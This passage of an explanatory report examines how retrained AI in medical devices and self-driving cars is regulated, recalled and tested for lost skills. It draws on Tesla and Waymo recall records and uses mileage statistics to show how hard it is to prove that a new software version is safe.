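The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its original text delayed the obligations for AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment until 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest, so the date in the Act's current text may be different.

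Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators work on common rules, published a final document on PCCPs on 6 August 2026. It covers only software changes, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Tracing a failure to an update

Experiments on stored data cannot show whether a retrained diagnostic model has harmed a patient. The pneumothorax, population-shift and Toronto studies all used images or records of past patients, and no doctor acted on the results.

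To link a missed diagnosis to an update, an investigator would need to know which version analyzed the scan and then run the previous version on the same scan. If the previous version detects the disease, the failure is an update regression, though not necessarily forgetting. Evidence of forgetting would be stronger if the new version failed on a group of similar cases that the previous version diagnosed correctly.

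Ordinary reporting is unlikely to supply this evidence. A doctor who notices that a device missed a tumour may not know that its software changed the month before. Some misdiagnoses also do not meet the formal criteria for an adverse event, so the FDA asks makers how they will track them. It also asks how they will record adverse events for each update and detect changes in particular patient groups. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*, the agency took public comments until 1 December 2025 on monitoring AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a response.

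The FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan to return devices to an earlier version. Going back quickly restores a skill lost in the update, but it also brings back the problem the update was meant to fix. If the hospital has replaced its scanners since the update, the old version may not work properly on images from the new ones.

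## How vehicle software updates are approved and checked

Countries differ in who must approve a change to a car's driving software. In Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, and must also approve some later updates. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after it learns of a defect.

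### Software updates under UN rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) is the main international rule on updating vehicle software. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules.) It came into force in January 2021 and applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, described its aim as making sure that a vehicle's software complies with the approval and keeps complying. The procedure has four steps:

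1. The maker sets up a system for planning, recording and delivering updates, and the authority audits it.
2. Before each update, the maker assesses whether the change affects anything the authority has approved.
3. If it does, the maker applies to extend the approval. If it does not, the maker can release the update without asking.
4. The maker records which software versions belong to the approval, using an identification number called the RXSWIN.

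The same steps apply to updates that a workshop installs by cable, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis. The audit in step 1 covers only the maker's procedures, whereas a predetermined change control plan for a medical device lists specific future changes.

Step 2 is hard to carry out for a retrained network. A maker that rewrites the code for the windscreen wipers can trace which other functions use that code, but retraining changes weights that many abilities share. To class such an update as harmless, the maker needs to compare the car's performance before and after the update. Regulation 156 requires the assessment but not this comparison.

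The vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software if an update fails or stops partway, as UL's *Software Update Management System* explains. This does not protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse, because nobody will reverse it until someone notices the problem.

### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, which will be UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

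The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News (2026) reported at the time of the vote that it would take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027. January fits the treaty procedure better, because the United Nations (2026) dated its formal notice to member countries 30 July and the treaty gives them six months to object.

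A maker will have to use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human. The main document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, says the drafts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of a parallel draft, says authorities would judge whether the maker's simulations are credible and could demand audits or more tests.

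A safety case has an advantage over a fixed test in dealing with forgetting because it has to cover the whole driving task. A software version that has lost a skill would still pass a fixed test that doesn't cover that skill. It is less clear how much of the evidence a maker will have to renew after each update. The drafting papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) include British draft provisions on software updates and a proposal to delete a paragraph on validating them. The proposal may have been meant only to remove duplication, since Regulation 156 already deals with updates.

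Some related rules already apply after the first approval. The European Union's own rules for automated driving require safety management throughout the system's lifetime and reports on how it performs in use. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on systems that assist a human driver, has sections on monitoring, software identification and changes to the vehicle type.

The forum adopted the automated driving rules under two treaties because the United States and some other countries do not belong to the treaty that requires government approval. A country that votes for a rule under the other treaty must consider adopting it at home but does not have to adopt it.

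### What US recall records say about updates

In the United States, a vehicle maker can send out an update without NHTSA's permission. If the maker or the agency later identifies a safety defect, the maker must report it and provide a remedy. This is a recall even if the remedy is software that every vehicle has already received. NHTSA reminded Waymo in a letter about an earlier recall that a company may not sell a vehicle with a reported defect until it has fixed the defect.

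Recall reports are therefore the best official record of updates that went wrong. The next table covers five recalls.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the vehicles did | Role of an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2021 | 11,728 | Braked or gave warnings for no reason | Introduced the fault |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Introduced the fault |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Was meant to repair it |
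| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | Repair still in development |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to hand signals | Was meant to repair it |

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-supervised system, to a limited group of customers. Reports of false alarms and sudden braking arrived the next morning. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update could break communication between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly and could assign negative speeds to other vehicles, which triggered the warnings and the brakes.

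In this update regression, the networks malfunctioned because of the software around them, not because of forgetting. The corrected version repaired the link between the chips. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It could reproduce the fault reliably within a day, so a test that woke the car from the low-power mode would probably have caught it before release.

Waymo's cars have long had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no problems at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus with flashing lights as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

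The update introduced this fault, and the car lost a behaviour it used to have. It is unclear whether this was forgetting, because Waymo does not say whether it retrained a network or rewrote some code. The new predictions may have been better on average and still have triggered the old feature at the wrong moment. To establish forgetting, Waymo would have to compare the old and new prediction software on the same recorded bus stops and confirm that the new version differed only in further training.

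Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but its vehicles continued to commit school bus violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar incidents there. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations and the Atlanta district six. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citations since March. The fix may have been incomplete, or some of the later violations may have had a different cause.

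In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covers the system from March 2022 to May 2026, so it gives no evidence that a single release introduced the fault. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

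*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

These incidents have at least three possible explanations. The June update may never have covered this kind of closure, it may have worked only some of the time, or a later update may have undone it. Only the last would be an update regression, and Waymo could check for it by running recordings of the autumn incidents through the June version. No public evidence links these incidents to forgetting.

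The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo car was following a police officer's signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed an update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. There is no sign that an earlier update caused the problem.

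None of the five records establishes that forgetting occurred, but they are not evidence that it is rare. A maker must describe the defect and the remedy in a recall report, but doesn't have to say which weights changed or how the previous version would have behaved.

### Keeping a safety case valid after retraining

Three voluntary standards address risks that the recall system does not. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system works as designed but does not recognise an overturned lorry. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and the developer is expected to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. Forgetting can add to the unknown hazardous group, because a scenario that the old version handled safely can become hazardous in the new one and remain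 unknown until someone tests it again.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety requirements for AI components in road vehicles, the data used to train and test them, and the argument that they are safe. Retraining changes the component and often the data, so the developer has to check whether the old evidence still supports that argument.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Developers must analyse the effect of a change and revise the safety case where the change undermines it. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case remains true on the road. If the claim is that a car stays stopped for school buses, a suitable indicator is how often it drives on per 1,000 encounters. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault in a similar way, while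 analysing a rise in such events.

That fault also shows that the analysis of a change has to cover the features that rely on the changed software. Suppose a safety case includes the claims that the car detects the flashing lights, that it waits while they flash, and that no other feature overrides the wait. The August update didn't directly change any of these behaviors, but it changed the predictions that one of the other features relied on, which made the third claim false. A developer who retested only the prediction software could have found an improvement and approved the release.

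None of the three standards limits how much of an earlier skill a new version may lose, so the developer has to propose and justify a limit.

### How many miles a new version needs

Miles on real roads are the most convincing evidence of safety, but a new version has few of them. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate $r$ per mile. The probability of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound on $r$ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

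$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate of road deaths in the United States, a company needs

$$n = \frac{3}{1.2\times10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a fatal crash. If there is one, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles, and with two it is about 525 million.

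Waymo has reached the first of these totals if we combine the miles driven by all its software versions. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. Waymo's recall reports refer to releases dated 7 November 2024, 20 August 2025 and 5 November 2025, and to another update in June 2026. Including the software used before the November 2024 release, the miles come from at least five versions. The true number must be much higher, because Waymo also has a normal release schedule, according to the school bus report.

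The August 2025 release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and its replacement arrived between 5 and 17 November. The fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, according to an NHTSA letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. At that pace, the fleet would cover 16 million miles in eight weeks. With no fatal crash over that distance, the upper bound would be about 19 per 100 million miles, more than 15 times the target.

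The fleet has grown since then. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and must have averaged about 3.4 million miles a week over the following year. Even at that pace, one version would have to stay in service unchanged for almost a year and a half to cover 250 million miles, which would be undesirable because its known faults would go unfixed during that time.

Changes in safety are easier to detect from more frequent events. Suppose a fleet normally has one injury crash per million miles, or an average of 16 in 16 million miles. If a new version doubled the rate, the company would expect 32 over the same distance. An alarm set at 24 crashes would detect the doubling about 93% of the time, and would go off about 4% of the time if the rate had not changed. If the new version raised the rate by only a quarter, the same alarm would detect the increase about one time in five.

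Pooling the miles from all software versions hides even large differences between them. If a version that drove 16 million of the 270 million miles had twice the crash rate of the others, the overall rate would rise by only 6%. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and checking software has worked so far. It also gives some reason to expect the next version to be safe, and that reason is stronger the more similar the new version is to the old ones, which a test of retention measures. The total ends in June, before Waymo completed an update on 6 November 2026, so it includes no miles driven with the software its cars now use.

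The school bus fault shows another limit of crash statistics. The faulty release caused no known collisions at school buses, so comparing crash rates would not have revealed the fault.

### Tests before and during a release

Developers therefore rely on tests with far more difficult situations than a new version would meet in a few weeks on the road. One method is to replay recorded drives through the new software. Waymo described a form of this in a 2020 paper on its public road safety data. Engineers simulated what would have happened if a test car's human operator had not taken control. Of the 47 reported contacts with other road users or objects, 29 came from these simulations and 18 happened on the road. Once the new version acts differently from the old one, the developer also has to simulate how other drivers would react.

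A fixed scenario set is better suited to finding forgetting, because every version is tested on the same situations. Waymo's 2022 paper *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes a set of dangerous situations drawn from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. The company compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver. For an update, it would also need to compare the new version with the previous one on each scenario. The set should also include scenes with the kinds of rare hazards on which the Knowledge Retention Rate is based.

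Such a set can find a fault quickly if it includes whatever triggers the fault. As with the 300 urgent cases for a medical model, 300 simulated bus stops would probably reveal a fault that occurs at one stop in 100. In Waymo's case, the trigger was another vehicle that the car seemed to be blocking, so 300 simulated stops on an empty street might not have revealed the fault.

The next safeguard is staged release, in which the company installs the new version on a few cars first, watches them, and then adds more. Tesla's limited release kept the fault to fewer than 12,000 cars, and 39 customers reported it within two days.

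Staged release also missed the school bus fault. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first event that the company later linked to the fault did not occur until 22 September. Citations were too rare for a small early release to reveal the fault reliably. There were twelve in about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had used the new version for a week, it would have driven 200,000 miles, with about a 15% chance of a citation. A 95% chance would have required about 3.6 million miles, or almost two weeks of driving by the whole fleet. Waymo could do somewhat better than these figures suggest, because its own monitoring can detect events that no police officer or bus camera records, but a staged release is still a weak test for anything that happens less than once in a million miles.

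If a fault gets through the checks, the fastest remedy may be to roll back to the previous version. Within hours of the first reports of one such fault, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On cars that already had it, Tesla switched off the collision warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. It released a corrected version the next day.

Waymo chose to repair the school bus fault rather than go back to the software version from before August. Going back might have been quicker, but it would have removed the newer version's improvements. On 30 October 2025, Waymo decided to issue a special release, which it began installing on 5 November and finished installing on 17 November. The last related citation came on 14 November.

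Rolling back an update doesn't help when the earlier versions have the same fault. Waymo's construction zone recall covers software going back to 2022, so the company had no good version to return to and took its cars off the freeways until a new one was ready. Waymo also restricted its cars after finding that they might slow down for a flooded road but still drive into the water. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while the permanent fix was still in development. Such restrictions also work against forgetting, if the company knows which skill the car has lost and can keep the car out of places that require it.
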